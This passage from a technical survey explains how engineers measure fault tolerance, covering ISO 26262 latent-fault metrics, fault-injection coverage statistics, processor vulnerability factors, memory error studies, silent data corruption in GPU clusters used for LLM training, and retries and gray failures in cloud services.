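ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, introduced a requirement for manufacturers to quantify latent faults. The first edition of its part on hardware (ISO, 2011) set out two metrics for how well a design copes with random hardware faults.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that comes from faults that cannot cause a dangerous failure on their own. In electric power steering, for example, one chip may calculate how hard the motor should push while another checks the result. If the checking chip fails, nobody is in danger as long as the first chip works. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out that the single-point metric counts such faults as safe. This is probably why the standard includes another metric for the ones that stay hidden.

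The latent-fault metric starts by setting aside the faults that are dangerous on their own. It then asks what share of the remaining fault rate is not latent:

latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults that are not dangerous on their own)

A fault counts as latent only if it can cause harm in combination with another fault, the driver does not notice it, and the car does not detect it. Detection has to be prompt, and *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a detected fault as one that a safety mechanism finds "within a prescribed time".

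The targets depend on the safety level, which runs from A to D according to how dangerous a malfunction would be.

| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target |
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% |

These targets are recommended at level B and required at level D. *ISO 26262:2018 Fault Analysis In Safety Mechanisms*, by Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, notes that the standard's second edition, from 2018, kept both metrics.

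Suppose a steering controller has 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 10 are dangerous on their own. Its single-point metric is 99%, enough for level D. If 150 of the other 990 faults are latent, its latent-fault metric is 1 − 150/990, or 84.8%, enough for level C but not D. If the manufacturer adds a self-test that runs whenever the driver starts the car, and the test finds 60 of the 150, the latent-fault metric rises to 90.9% and the controller qualifies for level D.

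The metric is a share, so it has some of the same weaknesses as coverage. If every fault rate doubles, the car has twice as many latent faults and the same score. A manufacturer could also raise the score without finding any more faults. If the safety-related hardware had another 600 harmless faults per billion hours, the original design would score 1 − 150/1,590, or 90.6%, and meet the target for level D, even though its latent fault rate would still be 150 per billion hours. The 2011 edition also requires manufacturers to evaluate whether the remaining risk from random hardware faults is low enough, either by calculating an overall probability or by examining the effect of each fault.

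## Fault injection and what a measured recovery rate can tell, 1993 to 2010

Waiting for natural faults is a slow way to measure coverage. A duplicated pair of computers that has a fault every 500 hours would take about 230 years to produce 4,000 faults. With fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose and count how often the system recovers. They can collect thousands of results in weeks, but these results measure recovery from the faults they chose, which may differ from the faults that occur in use.

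### The parts of an experiment

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, set out a general method in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*. They describe a series of experiments by four sets:

- the faults to inject
- the activity, or workload, that the system performs during the experiment
- the readouts, which record how the system behaves
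- the measures, such as coverage, that the experimenters calculate from the other three

Each experiment combines one fault with one workload. To avoid bias, the experimenters should draw both at random, in the proportions they expect in real operation. If the system recovers in k of n experiments, the estimated coverage is k/n.

A fault may never cause an error because the workload does not use the faulty part, and Arlat and colleagues leave such experiments out of k and n when they measure how the system handles errors. A system that has not recovered when observation ends counts as a failure, and if it would have recovered later, the estimate is too low. An error that seems harmless may also still be present when observation ends, so the cautious choice is to count an error as unhandled if the system never detected it, even if service continued normally.

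The order of events can also matter. In *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, Arlat and Moraes describe a run in which a system issues an error code and then delivers a wrong result. The run counts as a successful detection if the first event determines the outcome, but as a failure if wrong results take priority. Two analysts could therefore calculate different coverage figures from the same logs.

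### The Delta-4 experiments

Arlat and colleagues applied the method to Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant network of computers. Their test network had four computers, each connected through a controller board. A board that detected a fault in its own hardware was supposed to disconnect its computer from the network. The boards also ran a communication protocol that had to keep the other three computers working together correctly.

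The team injected faults into one board by forcing the pins of its chips to 0 or 1, up to three pins at a time. Most of these faults were intermittent. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of testing. Current sensors showed that 93% of the injected faults caused errors.

| Controller board | Protocol version | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking | 2 | 85.02% |
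| Limited self-checking | 2.3 | 90.32% |
| Enhanced self-checking | 2.5 | 99.55% |

In the last row, the network failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 errors. Partial tests of protocol 2.5 on the old board showed no significant change from version 2.3, so the improvement over the second row came mainly from the new board.

The experiments also showed that a fault on one board sometimes disconnected healthy computers too, which a model drawn up in advance could have left out. The team added this possibility to its model of the network.

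### From coverage to predicted failures

An injection experiment cannot show how often faults occur in normal use. Arlat and colleagues therefore combine the measured coverage with a separate estimate of the fault rate:

chance of working until time t = chance of no fault before t + chance that a fault occurs and the system recovers

This leaves out failures caused by running out of spares. They argue that such failures are usually far rarer than failed recoveries, especially on short missions. If faults are rare, the equation reduces to the familiar product of the fault rate and (1 − coverage).

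For Delta-4, they assumed that 10% of faults occur in the controller boards and 90% in the computers. If the unit of time is the average time between faults in one computer and its board, four computers have four faults per unit, 0.4 of them in the boards. The network fails to tolerate 0.45% of the board faults, which gives 0.4 × 0.0045 = 0.0018 failures per unit. The network should therefore last about 550 times as long as a single computer.

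This matches their pessimistic case, in which losing any healthy computer stops the whole network. They estimate a gain of about 500 times in that case, and about 2,000 times if the network can survive the loss of two computers at once. Given the uncertainty in the measured coverage, these gains could range from 400 to 800 times and from 800 to 4,000 times, respectively. With the first version's 85% coverage, the same rough calculation gives a gain of only 17 times.

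These predictions also depend on a coverage that the experiments did not measure. Arlat and colleagues assumed that the network handles every fault in the computers themselves, because the computers vote on their results. If voting missed one in 1,000 of these faults, the missed faults would add 3.6 × 0.001 = 0.0036 failures per unit of time, twice as many as the boards cause. The gain in the pessimistic case would drop from about 550 times to 185.

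### How many faults to inject

If experiments are independent and each has the same chance of recovery, the number of recoveries follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the estimated coverage c is then

standard error = √(c(1 − c)/n)

For 18 failures in 4,019 experiments, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Arlat and colleagues give limits of 99.34% and 99.70%.

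The two-standard-error rule works poorly when coverage is close to 100%. With one failure in 1,000 experiments, it gives 99.9% plus or minus 0.2 points, so the upper limit is above 100%. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) examined this problem in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* and used methods that do not need the normal approximation.

With no failures at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if coverage were certainly perfect. A better bound comes from asking how high the failure probability p could be without making n successes in a row very unlikely. The chance of n successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

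upper 95% limit for p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. If a complication has not occurred in 100 operations, for example, its risk could still be as high as 3%.

To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9%, engineers need about 3,000 injected errors without a failure. For 99.99% they need about 30,000, which would take 104 days at the pace of the Delta-4 experiments. If one failure occurs in n injections, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would need more than 1.5 times as many experiments. These limits account only for sampling error, and they apply to real operation only if the injected faults are representative of real ones.

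### Weighting the results

Simple random sampling can waste experiments on common faults. If a dangerous fault makes up 1% of the total, 1,000 random injections will include only about ten examples of it. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing faults into classes and choosing how many to inject from each. The experimenters then have to weight the coverage of each class by its share of faults in the field:

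overall coverage = sum over all classes of (field share × coverage of the class)

Arlat and Moraes work through an example with three modules and 150 injected faults in each. Coverage here means detection coverage.

| Module | Faults detected | Coverage | Share of real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 150 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 110 of 150 | 73% | 15% |
| 3 | 140 of 150 | 93% | 5% |

Pooling all 450 experiments gives a coverage of 78%, but weighting each module by its share of real faults gives 69%. The pooled figure is too high because a third of the experiments were on the module with the highest coverage, where only 5% of real faults occur. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure, about 74% to 82%, excludes 69%. More experiments in the same proportions would narrow this interval but not correct the bias.

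Stratification also complicates the confidence limits, because each class has its own uncertainty. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998) compared several ways of calculating these limits in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*. Their best method still gave more cautious limits than simple random sampling would. Finding the weights is the larger difficulty, since they come from field data that may not exist for a new system. But Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) warned in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* that a coverage figure means nothing unless one knows how likely each fault and each workload is.

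### Comparing two versions by coverage

Even with the right mix of faults, ranking two programs by coverage can produce the wrong order of reliability. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) demonstrates this for random bit flips in memory. Its toy program runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a bit can flip at 128 combinations of time and place. In 48 of them the flip spoils the output, so coverage is 62.5%. Adding four instructions that do nothing lengthens the run to 12 cycles and raises the number of combinations to 192. Only the same 48 spoil the output, so coverage rises to 75% although the program is no more reliable.

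Schirmeier and colleagues found the same effect in a real test program after adding checksums and duplicate data. Coverage rose from 87.1% to 98.8%, yet the protected version was almost six times as likely to fail in a run. It took 32 times as long to run and used nearly twice as much memory, so it had 61 times as many opportunities for a bit flip, while the share of flips that did harm fell only by a factor of ten. They therefore recommend comparing the total number of harmful flips across all possible times and places, which is proportional to the probability of failure.

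### Why a checker has no coverage of its own

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) analysed systems in which a main component computes a result and a checker raises an alarm if it finds the result wrong. One example is a program that calculates sines. Its checker raises an alarm if the output is greater than 1, because no sine is greater than 1, or if it is clearly greater than the input.

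This checker's coverage depends on the bugs in the main component. The checker catches every error (100% coverage) if a bug makes the component return 1.2 for every input, but none (0% coverage) if the bug makes it return 0 every time.

Improving the main component can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose a program gives ten wrong answers per 1,000 inputs and the checker catches all of them. A programmer fixes the bug that causes them but introduces another, which causes one wrong answer per 1,000 that the checker misses. The program now gives a tenth as many wrong answers, but silent failures have risen from none to one per 1,000.

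The mix of errors also matters, as it does with an agent's loud and quiet tool faults. For example, a checker might catch 99% of type A errors and 20% of type B errors (the numbers are invented).

| Mix of errors (A:B) | Coverage | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10, as injected | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 20% = 91.1% | 8.9% |
| 50:50, in the field | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 20% = 59.5% | 40.5% |

The same checker misses more than four times as large a share of errors in the field as in the experiment. With 10,000 injected errors, the 95% confidence interval for the first row would be only about 90.5% to 91.7%. If the experimenters report the two types of error separately, someone who learns the field mix can correct the estimate, unless the field contains a third type that nobody injected. Popov and Strigini point out that, in principle, a change of environment can move coverage to any value from 0%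 to 100%.

### The covariance term

The inputs matter as well as the bugs. Engineers might test a checker separately on each kind of input and average the results according to how often users submit each kind. It seems natural to multiply the average share of errors missed by the failure rate of the main component. Popov and Strigini show that this leaves out a term:

rate of undetected failures = P(1 − C) − covariance

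Here P is the main component's average failure rate and C is the checker's average coverage, both weighted by how often each input occurs. The covariance between failure rate and coverage is positive if the checker tends to work better on inputs where the main component fails more often, and negative if it tends to work worse on them.

Suppose half of all inputs are easy and half are hard. The main component fails on 0.1% of easy inputs and 1.9% of hard ones, an average of 1%. Two checkers each have an average coverage of 70%.

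| | Coverage on easy inputs | Coverage on hard inputs | Undetected failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | 90% | 50% | 48 |
| Checker 2 | 50% | 90% | 12 |

Without the covariance, the calculation gives 1% × 30%, or 30 undetected failures per 10,000 inputs, for each checker. The covariance is −0.0018 for the first checker, which adds 18 to that count, and +0.0018 for the second, which subtracts 18.

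Engineers cannot treat 30 as a bound in either direction, because the covariance could plausibly be positive or negative. If they knew it was never negative, 30 would be a safe upper limit, and if they knew it was never positive, 30 would be a lower limit. Inputs that confuse the main component may confuse the checker too, or the checker's designers may have concentrated on cases they knew to be difficult. To find out, engineers would have to know which inputs cause failures through the main component's remaining bugs, and they would probably have fixed those bugs if they knew. The only certain upper limit is the trivial one of 100, the total number of failures by the main component.

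Engineers can avoid the covariance problem by observing real failures and calculating the fraction that the checker caught. But a reliable system produces few real failures, which is why engineers turned to fault injection.

### Radiation and software bugs

Popov and Strigini contrast two uses of fault injection. In the first, engineers test how a computer copes with cosmic radiation, which can flip bits in its chips. They expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, spread over the chips in the same way. Faults occur more often, but there is no reason to expect a different mix of faults, so the measured coverage should also hold in normal use.

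The radiation must not be so strong that a second fault often arrives while the system is still recovering from the first. Engineers can check this by comparing the time between faults with the recovery time. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) tested a small processor in a neutron beam with energies similar to those in the atmosphere. The researchers kept the error rate below one per 2,000 program runs, so two errors in the same run were very unlikely.

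A beam test can also provide an error rate, which other kinds of injection cannot. Researchers divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre, then multiply by the rate at which neutrons arrive naturally. If 100 billion neutrons per square centimetre cause 50 errors in the beam, then a chip exposed to 10 neutrons per square centimetre each hour should have one error per 200 million hours. Software fault injection cannot produce such a rate because, as *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes, it assumes that a fault has already occurred.

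The second use is to compare software products by adding the same kinds of bug to each and counting how many each one tolerates. Each altered copy has all the product's real bugs plus an artificial one. Popov and Strigini argue that a product's response to the artificial bug may be unrelated to its response to the real ones. They also reject the common fallback position that the ranking is right even if the percentages may be wrong.

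The ranking of two products can reverse when the mix of errors changes. Suppose the checker that catches 99% of type A errors and 20% of type B has a competitor that catches 85% and 80%. The first product catches more errors overall with the injected 90:10 mix (91.1% against 84.5%), but fewer with a 50:50 mix (59.5% against 82.5%). Real products are even harder to compare, because each has its own bugs and therefore its own mix of errors.

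Direct evidence also shows that injected bugs differ from real ones. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using an established method of imitating programmers' mistakes. The systems' regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently detected up to 72% of the injected bugs, so those bugs were unlike the ones that remain in finished software. This does not show how far off coverage estimates are, because a bug that is easy to find in testing may or may not be easy to handle in operation.

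Researchers who inject faults into AI agents have a similar problem if they do not know how often each fault occurs in real use.

### What fault injection is still good for

Popov and Strigini accept that fault injection helps engineers find defects in recovery mechanisms. The mix of faults hardly matters for this purpose, because a single plausible fault that the system mishandles is enough to reveal a defect. The Delta-4 team tested several releases of its protocol and used the results to debug it.

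Fault injection can also set a minimum standard. A buyer can reject any product that cannot survive a certain list of faults, without claiming that the products that pass will be reliable or that the one with the highest score is the best.

Popov and Strigini want anyone who uses a measured coverage to predict recovery in a new environment to argue why it should hold there and how large the error could be. For faults caused by radiation, physics provides most of that argument. For software bugs, they want researchers to compare predictions from fault injection with failures in real operation, because a method with wrong assumptions may still be accurate enough for some kinds of system.

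## Counting corrected and harmless faults in computer hardware, 2003 to 2026

A neutron beam can show how often radiation flips bits in a processor, but many of these flips do no harm, even without error correction. The flipped bit may be in an empty slot, for example, or in an instruction whose result the program never uses. An engineer who counts every flip as a wrong output will therefore underestimate the chip's reliability.

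### The architectural vulnerability factor

In 2003, chip designers proposed a way to estimate how many faults matter. They defined the architectural vulnerability factor of a structure on a chip, such as the queue in which instructions wait, as the probability that a fault there changes the program's final output. Then

visible error rate = raw fault rate × architectural vulnerability factor

In an unprotected chip, each visible error is a silent failure. The factor is 0% for the branch predictor, which guesses which instructions come next, because a wrong guess slows the program but doesn't change the result. It is close to 100% for the program counter, which tracks the program's position. For a single storage cell, the factor is the share of time the cell holds a bit that matters. A cell that holds such a bit for 1 million out of 10 million cycles has a factor of 10%.

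To calculate the factor for a whole structure, designers run programs on a simulated processor and sort the bits. They assume that every bit matters until they can show otherwise. They can rule out:

- bits in empty slots, and bits that the processor will not read again
- bits of instructions that the processor started after a wrong guess and will discard
- most bits of padding instructions, which do nothing
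- most bits of instructions whose results the program never uses
- bits that cannot change the result of an operation, such as one input of a logical OR when the other input is 1

Even a useless instruction contains some bits that matter. For instance, a flipped bit in its destination could make it overwrite a value the program needs.

The designers simulated 26 benchmark programs on a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2. Only about 45% of instructions could affect the output. Another 26% were padding, and about 20% produced results that the programs never used. The instruction queue's factor averaged 28% and ranged from 14% to 47% across programs. The factor for the execution units, which carry out the instructions, averaged 9%, partly because instructions spend less time there than in the queue.

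The average number of useful instructions in the queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. In one benchmark, 0.23 useful instructions arrived per cycle and stayed for 92 cycles, so the queue held about 21 on average. In another, 1.23 arrived per cycle and stayed for 17 cycles, which also gives about 21. Both programs filled about a third of the queue's 64 slots with useful instructions, although the second processed them about five times as fast.

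The queue has 64 slots of about 100 bits each, or 6,400 bits. At 0.001 flips per bit per billion hours, which was at the low end of the predictions at the time, it would have 6.4 flips per billion hours. Multiplying by the 28% factor gives 1.8 wrong outputs per billion hours. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would have a flip in one of the queues about every 65 days, but a wrong output from this cause only about every 230 days.

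The true figure is probably lower still, because the method counts every doubtful bit as one that matters. In *rACE*, Chatzidimitriou and Gizopoulos compared the method with fault injection on the register file, a small store for the values a processor is working on. The basic method overestimated vulnerability by a factor of 2.3, and refined versions by 1.8. Their own method, which traces a program backwards from its output, reduced the factor to 1.45. An overestimate is safe for a designer who needs an upper limit, but it can lead the designer to add protection that the chip does not need.

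### Stopping for harmless errors

The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit that reveals that a single bit has flipped but not which one. The chip therefore cannot repair the error, but it can stop before it delivers a wrong output. If it stops for every error it detects, it will also stop for harmless ones.

Of 100 random flips in the queue, about 30 land in empty slots, 42 hit other bits that do not matter, and 28 hit bits that do. If a parity check caught all 70 flips outside the empty slots, the chip would have no silent failures, but it would stop 70 times, and 42 of those stops would be unnecessary. The real number of stops would be lower, because the processor never reads some of those bits again and so never checks them. Parity bits can also flip, which adds false alarms. A processor can avoid some unnecessary stops by ignoring an error in an instruction that it is about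 to discard.

Stopping can still be better than continuing with an error. In *Dependability Analysis of Data Storage Systems in Presence of Soft Errors*, Kishani, Tahoori and Asadi (2021) simulated bit flips in the computers that control large storage systems. Errors that the hardware detected but could not correct mostly made data unavailable while a controller restarted. Undetected errors caused the loss of users' data.

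Another option is to limit how long a flipped bit can do harm. In simulations from 2005, emptying a processor's data cache every 100,000 instructions more than halved the cache's vulnerability factor, because the processor then fetched fresh copies of the data. Emptying the cache this often slowed the processor by only 0.19% on average.

### Memory that logs its corrections

Most server memory can detect and repair a flipped bit, and the hardware counts its corrections. The usual error-correcting code corrects any single wrong bit in a word of memory and detects, but cannot correct, two wrong bits. A stronger type, called chipkill, can correct up to four adjacent bits, enough to work around one completely broken memory chip.

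In *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009) counted corrected memory errors in most of Google's servers between January 2006 and June 2008 and found that they were common.

| | Share affected per year |
|---|---|
| Machines with a corrected error | About 33% |
| Memory modules with a corrected error | Over 8% |
| Machines with an uncorrectable error | 1.3% |
| Memory modules with an uncorrectable error | 0.22% |

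The average module had nearly 4,000 corrected errors a year, but more than 90% of modules had none. Among those with errors, the median was between 42 and 167, depending on the type of server, and the worst 20% of these modules produced over 94% of the errors.

Schroeder and colleagues concluded that permanent defects probably caused most of the errors. Random flips from radiation would be spread more evenly, whereas one damaged cell can cause an error every time the computer reads it. Ten thousand corrected errors may therefore come from a single fault. The count also depends on load. At the same temperature, servers with above-median load had two to three times as many corrected errors as those with below-median load, so the count can rise without any new damage.

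Systems that correct similar numbers of errors can also have very different risks of errors they cannot correct. Average counts of corrected errors were similar across server types, but uncorrectable errors affected 0.25% to 0.4% of memory modules a year in servers with the simpler error-correcting code and 0.05% to 0.08% in those with chipkill. The researchers could not be certain that the code explained the difference, but they found no better explanation in temperature, load, age or manufacturer.

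### Corrected errors as a warning

Corrected errors increase the chance of an uncorrectable one. In the Google data, an uncorrectable error was 27 to more than 400 times as likely in a month with corrected errors as in a month without them. Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error within the same 30 days.

Even so, a corrected error is a poor reason to replace a module. The risk without corrected errors is so small that even after this increase, the chance of an uncorrectable error was only 0.1% to 2.3% per month. If an operator replaced 1,000 modules at the upper end of that range, about 23 of them would otherwise have had an uncorrectable error within the month. The operator would also miss the 20% to 35% of uncorrectable errors that had no recent corrected error before them. Statistical models that also included the number of errors and the type of module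 did not predict uncorrectable errors much better.

A much later study, *M2-MFP* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), did better by looking at where the errors occurred. It used nine months of logs from Huawei's cloud service in 2024, covering over 70,000 modules with corrected errors, of which more than 1,700 (about 2.4%) failed. The researchers trained their model on the first five months and tested it on the other four. The task was to predict whether a module would fail within about a week, with at least 15 minutes' notice.

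| Method | Alarms that were right | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule about which bits are wrong together | 5% | 48% |
| Earlier machine-learning model | 18% | 31% |
| Model by Xie and colleagues | 32% | 39% |

For every 100 modules that failed, the new model would raise about 123 alarms, 39 of them correct. When the researchers removed information about the positions of the wrong bits from one half of the model, the share of failures it predicted fell from 29% to 18%.

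These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the data include only modules with corrected errors, and some modules fail without any. However, when Huawei's operators get an alarm, they move the customer's work to another server, run a stress test, and replace the module only if the test confirms a problem, so a false alarm does not lead them to throw away a good module.

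### Chips that compute wrongly without an alarm

Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but they don't detect when a processor adds or multiplies wrongly and then stores the wrong answer. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In 2021, Google and Facebook (now Meta) each reported that some processors in their data centres repeatedly made such errors. According to a later summary by ZenML, a software company, Meta found about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays.

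Training a large language model is especially vulnerable to silent corruption, because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on the same calculation for weeks and one wrong number can spread to all of them. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from two companies. Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed about 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption, which works out at one case every eight days. Google found a case every week or two in its clusters. Both figures include only detected cases.

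Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Counts of corrected memory errors were unrelated to the data corruption, and temperature and clock speed looked normal, so an operator relying on the usual logs would have had no warning. Only a quarter of the GPUs showed the problem in tests before entering service, while 40% first showed it after about a year.

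The defects were also hard to trigger. Some GPUs made mistakes only in certain operations or with numbers in a certain range, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. When the researchers repeated the exact work that had raised suspicion, it went wrong every time on some GPUs but as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions on others. In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same machines. Six of the runs had sudden jumps in the loss, a measure of prediction error, and the jumps came at different points.

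Training can also mask corruption. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of a normal run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors into the matrix multiplications of a model in training and report that corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise, but can also make the loss jump or stop the model from improving. Finished models can also tolerate some faults. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed some tasks despite bit flips in their models' weights.

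Closer monitoring slows computation and can change the error rate it is meant to measure. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checking the output of every operation added 684% to the running time. On two defective GPUs, heavy monitoring lowered the error rate, probably because it changed the timing of the calculations. Checking only when GPUs exchanged data added 4.3% to the running time and could identify a faulty GPU, but not the operation that had gone wrong.

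### Checking the arithmetic during training

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a cheaper system that ByteDance ran during real training. Aegis uses two kinds of check.

The first uses work that the GPUs already do twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. If the software performs the operations in a fixed order, a healthy GPU produces the same bits both times. Aegis keeps a short fingerprint of each result and compares the fingerprints.

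The second check is a sum that must agree in two ways. Suppose a GPU multiplies two small matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. Aegis can get the same totals without the full product. It adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplies A by those two numbers, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU had calculated 23 instead of 22, the first row of AB would add up to 42 instead of 41. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying them again.

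The totals never agree exactly because GPUs round their results to 16 bits to save time and memory, and this rounding can hide a real error. Aegis therefore adds up the numbers before the GPU rounds them, while they still have 32 bits. In tests with injected errors, this method detected nearly all errors as small as the typical rounding difference that remained between the totals. Summing the rounded results worked similarly well only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

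A mismatch between the totals suggests corruption but doesn't prove it, so Aegis saves the numbers it needs, repeats the calculation when a GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports corruption only if the two results differ. This avoids stopping for harmless differences, at least those caused by ordinary rounding.

In 35 million GPU hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one per 1.9 million GPU hours, or about one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Fifteen of the 18 caused no visible failure in training, so engineers who waited for visible failures would have missed them. Incidents became rarer as engineers removed faulty GPUs, falling from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

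Aegis slowed training by 0.86%. ByteDance kept the slowdown this low by running the sum check on only a sample of operations. In separate tests, checking all the matrix multiplications added up to 2.6% overhead. The count of 18 is a lower limit because some errors may have occurred in operations that Aegis did not check.

All the incidents came from GPUs that produced errors again later, which suggests lasting defects rather than temporary faults caused by radiation. Restarting a GPU could hide the problem for a while. One GPU passed every offline test after a restart, then corrupted data again a month later. Another incident came from a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the error-correcting code missed. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, had ruled out memory as a source of corruption because such codes protect it.

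Lei and colleagues then tested Aegis on eight machines with known defects, running a training task ten times on each. Aegis detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those tests, because the machines had passed offline screening before they went into service. No single check in Aegis detected all eight, so the result depended on combining checks.

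To look for corruption that Aegis had missed, the researchers also replayed whole training tasks and investigated unexpected crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that Aegis did not check. Aegis found 13 of the 14 GPUs known to be faulty, or 93%, but its true detection coverage could be lower because the 14 exclude any faulty GPU that every method missed. Replays can easily miss a faulty GPU. On one GPU with a known defect, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong, and at that rate a faulty GPU would pass ten runs in a row about 82% of the time.

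## Retries and failover in cloud services, 2016 to 2022

A large cloud service runs on thousands of machines, and some of them are likely to be faulty at any moment. The service handles these faults mainly through retries, which send a failed request again, and failover, which moves work to another machine or data centre. Like error-correcting memory, both can keep results correct while errors become more common. But they also create extra work, often when the service is already having problems.

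### What three retries hide

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the software allows three retries. A request fails only if all four attempts fail, which has probability p⁴. The software always makes one attempt. It makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p² and a fourth with probability p³, so

attempts per request = 1 + p + p² + p³ = (1 − p⁴)/(1 − p)

| Attempts that fail (p) | Requests that fail | Attempts per request |
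|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.8% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.88 |
| 100% | 100% | 4 |

With a million requests a day and a 1% chance that any attempt fails, users would see one failure every 100 days. If that chance rises to 10%, 99.99% of requests still succeed and most operators would probably call the service healthy, but failed attempts rise from about 10,000 a day to 111,000. At 30%, users see failures in 0.8% of requests, and the service has to handle 42% more attempts than requests.

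The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but failures often share a cause. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a faulty software update that makes a service return an error for every request. Retries can't fix that kind of failure. Suppose 1% of attempts fail, half because of brief problems on single machines and half because the whole service is down. Retries fix nearly all the failures from brief problems but none of the others, so 0.5% of requests still fail, which is 500,000 times the rate the formula predicts.

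An operator can check whether failures are independent by logging first and second attempts separately. If they are, second attempts fail at the same rate as first attempts. In this example, 1% of first attempts fail, but about half of second attempts do.

### Gray failure

Failover depends on detecting a failure, but automatic health checks can pass while users get errors. Peng Huang and colleagues called this gray failure in a 2017 paper about Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Colyer's *Gray failure*, a blog summary of the paper, they define it as a case where at least one application that uses the system finds it unhealthy while the system's own failure detector finds it healthy.

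In some incidents, customers' virtual machines had severe network problems that the failure detector missed. It received their health signals through a program on the host computer, which communicated with the virtual machines over a local connection. That connection still worked, so the signals kept arriving, and nobody acted until a customer complained.

In another incident, the repair mechanisms spread the problem:

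1. A storage server ran short of capacity, but a bug kept the storage manager from detecting it.
2. The manager kept sending requests to the server until it crashed.
3. The server rebooted, still short of capacity, and the cycle repeated.
4. The failure detector registered the repeated reboots, classed the server as beyond repair and took it out of service.
5. The remaining servers had to take over its load, which pushed more of them into the same cycle and eventually caused a widespread outage.

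Peng Huang's team found that many systems decline in a similar order. At first the system suppresses minor faults. Then users notice that it is getting worse, but the detector registers no problem. Finally the system stops working, and the detector registers the failure. A memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory, is a typical example.

Deciding where to look for gray failures is hard. Checks deep inside a system can miss what users experience, while checks close to the users may detect faults too late, because retries and other repairs mask the early ones. The team proposed combining observations from many parts of the system.

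Demirbas (2019), in *Paper review. Gray Failure*, objected that the real problem is an incomplete specification, because engineers who had written down what healthy behaviour means for users would have built checks for it. Peng Huang's team had argued that a cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses its system. Demirbas's advice, "don't ever mask a fault silently", is close to Bainbridge's and useful whichever view is right. Otherwise, operators will gradually get used to worsening performance.

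### Metastable failure

Retries can also prolong an outage after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A brief trigger, such as a surge in traffic, overloads the service, and a feedback loop then keeps it overloaded.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a system that can handle 300 queries per second and normally receives 280. When a disturbance makes the answers late, clients stop waiting and send each query again. The system now receives 560 queries per second, so its answers stay late and clients keep retrying, even after the disturbance ends.

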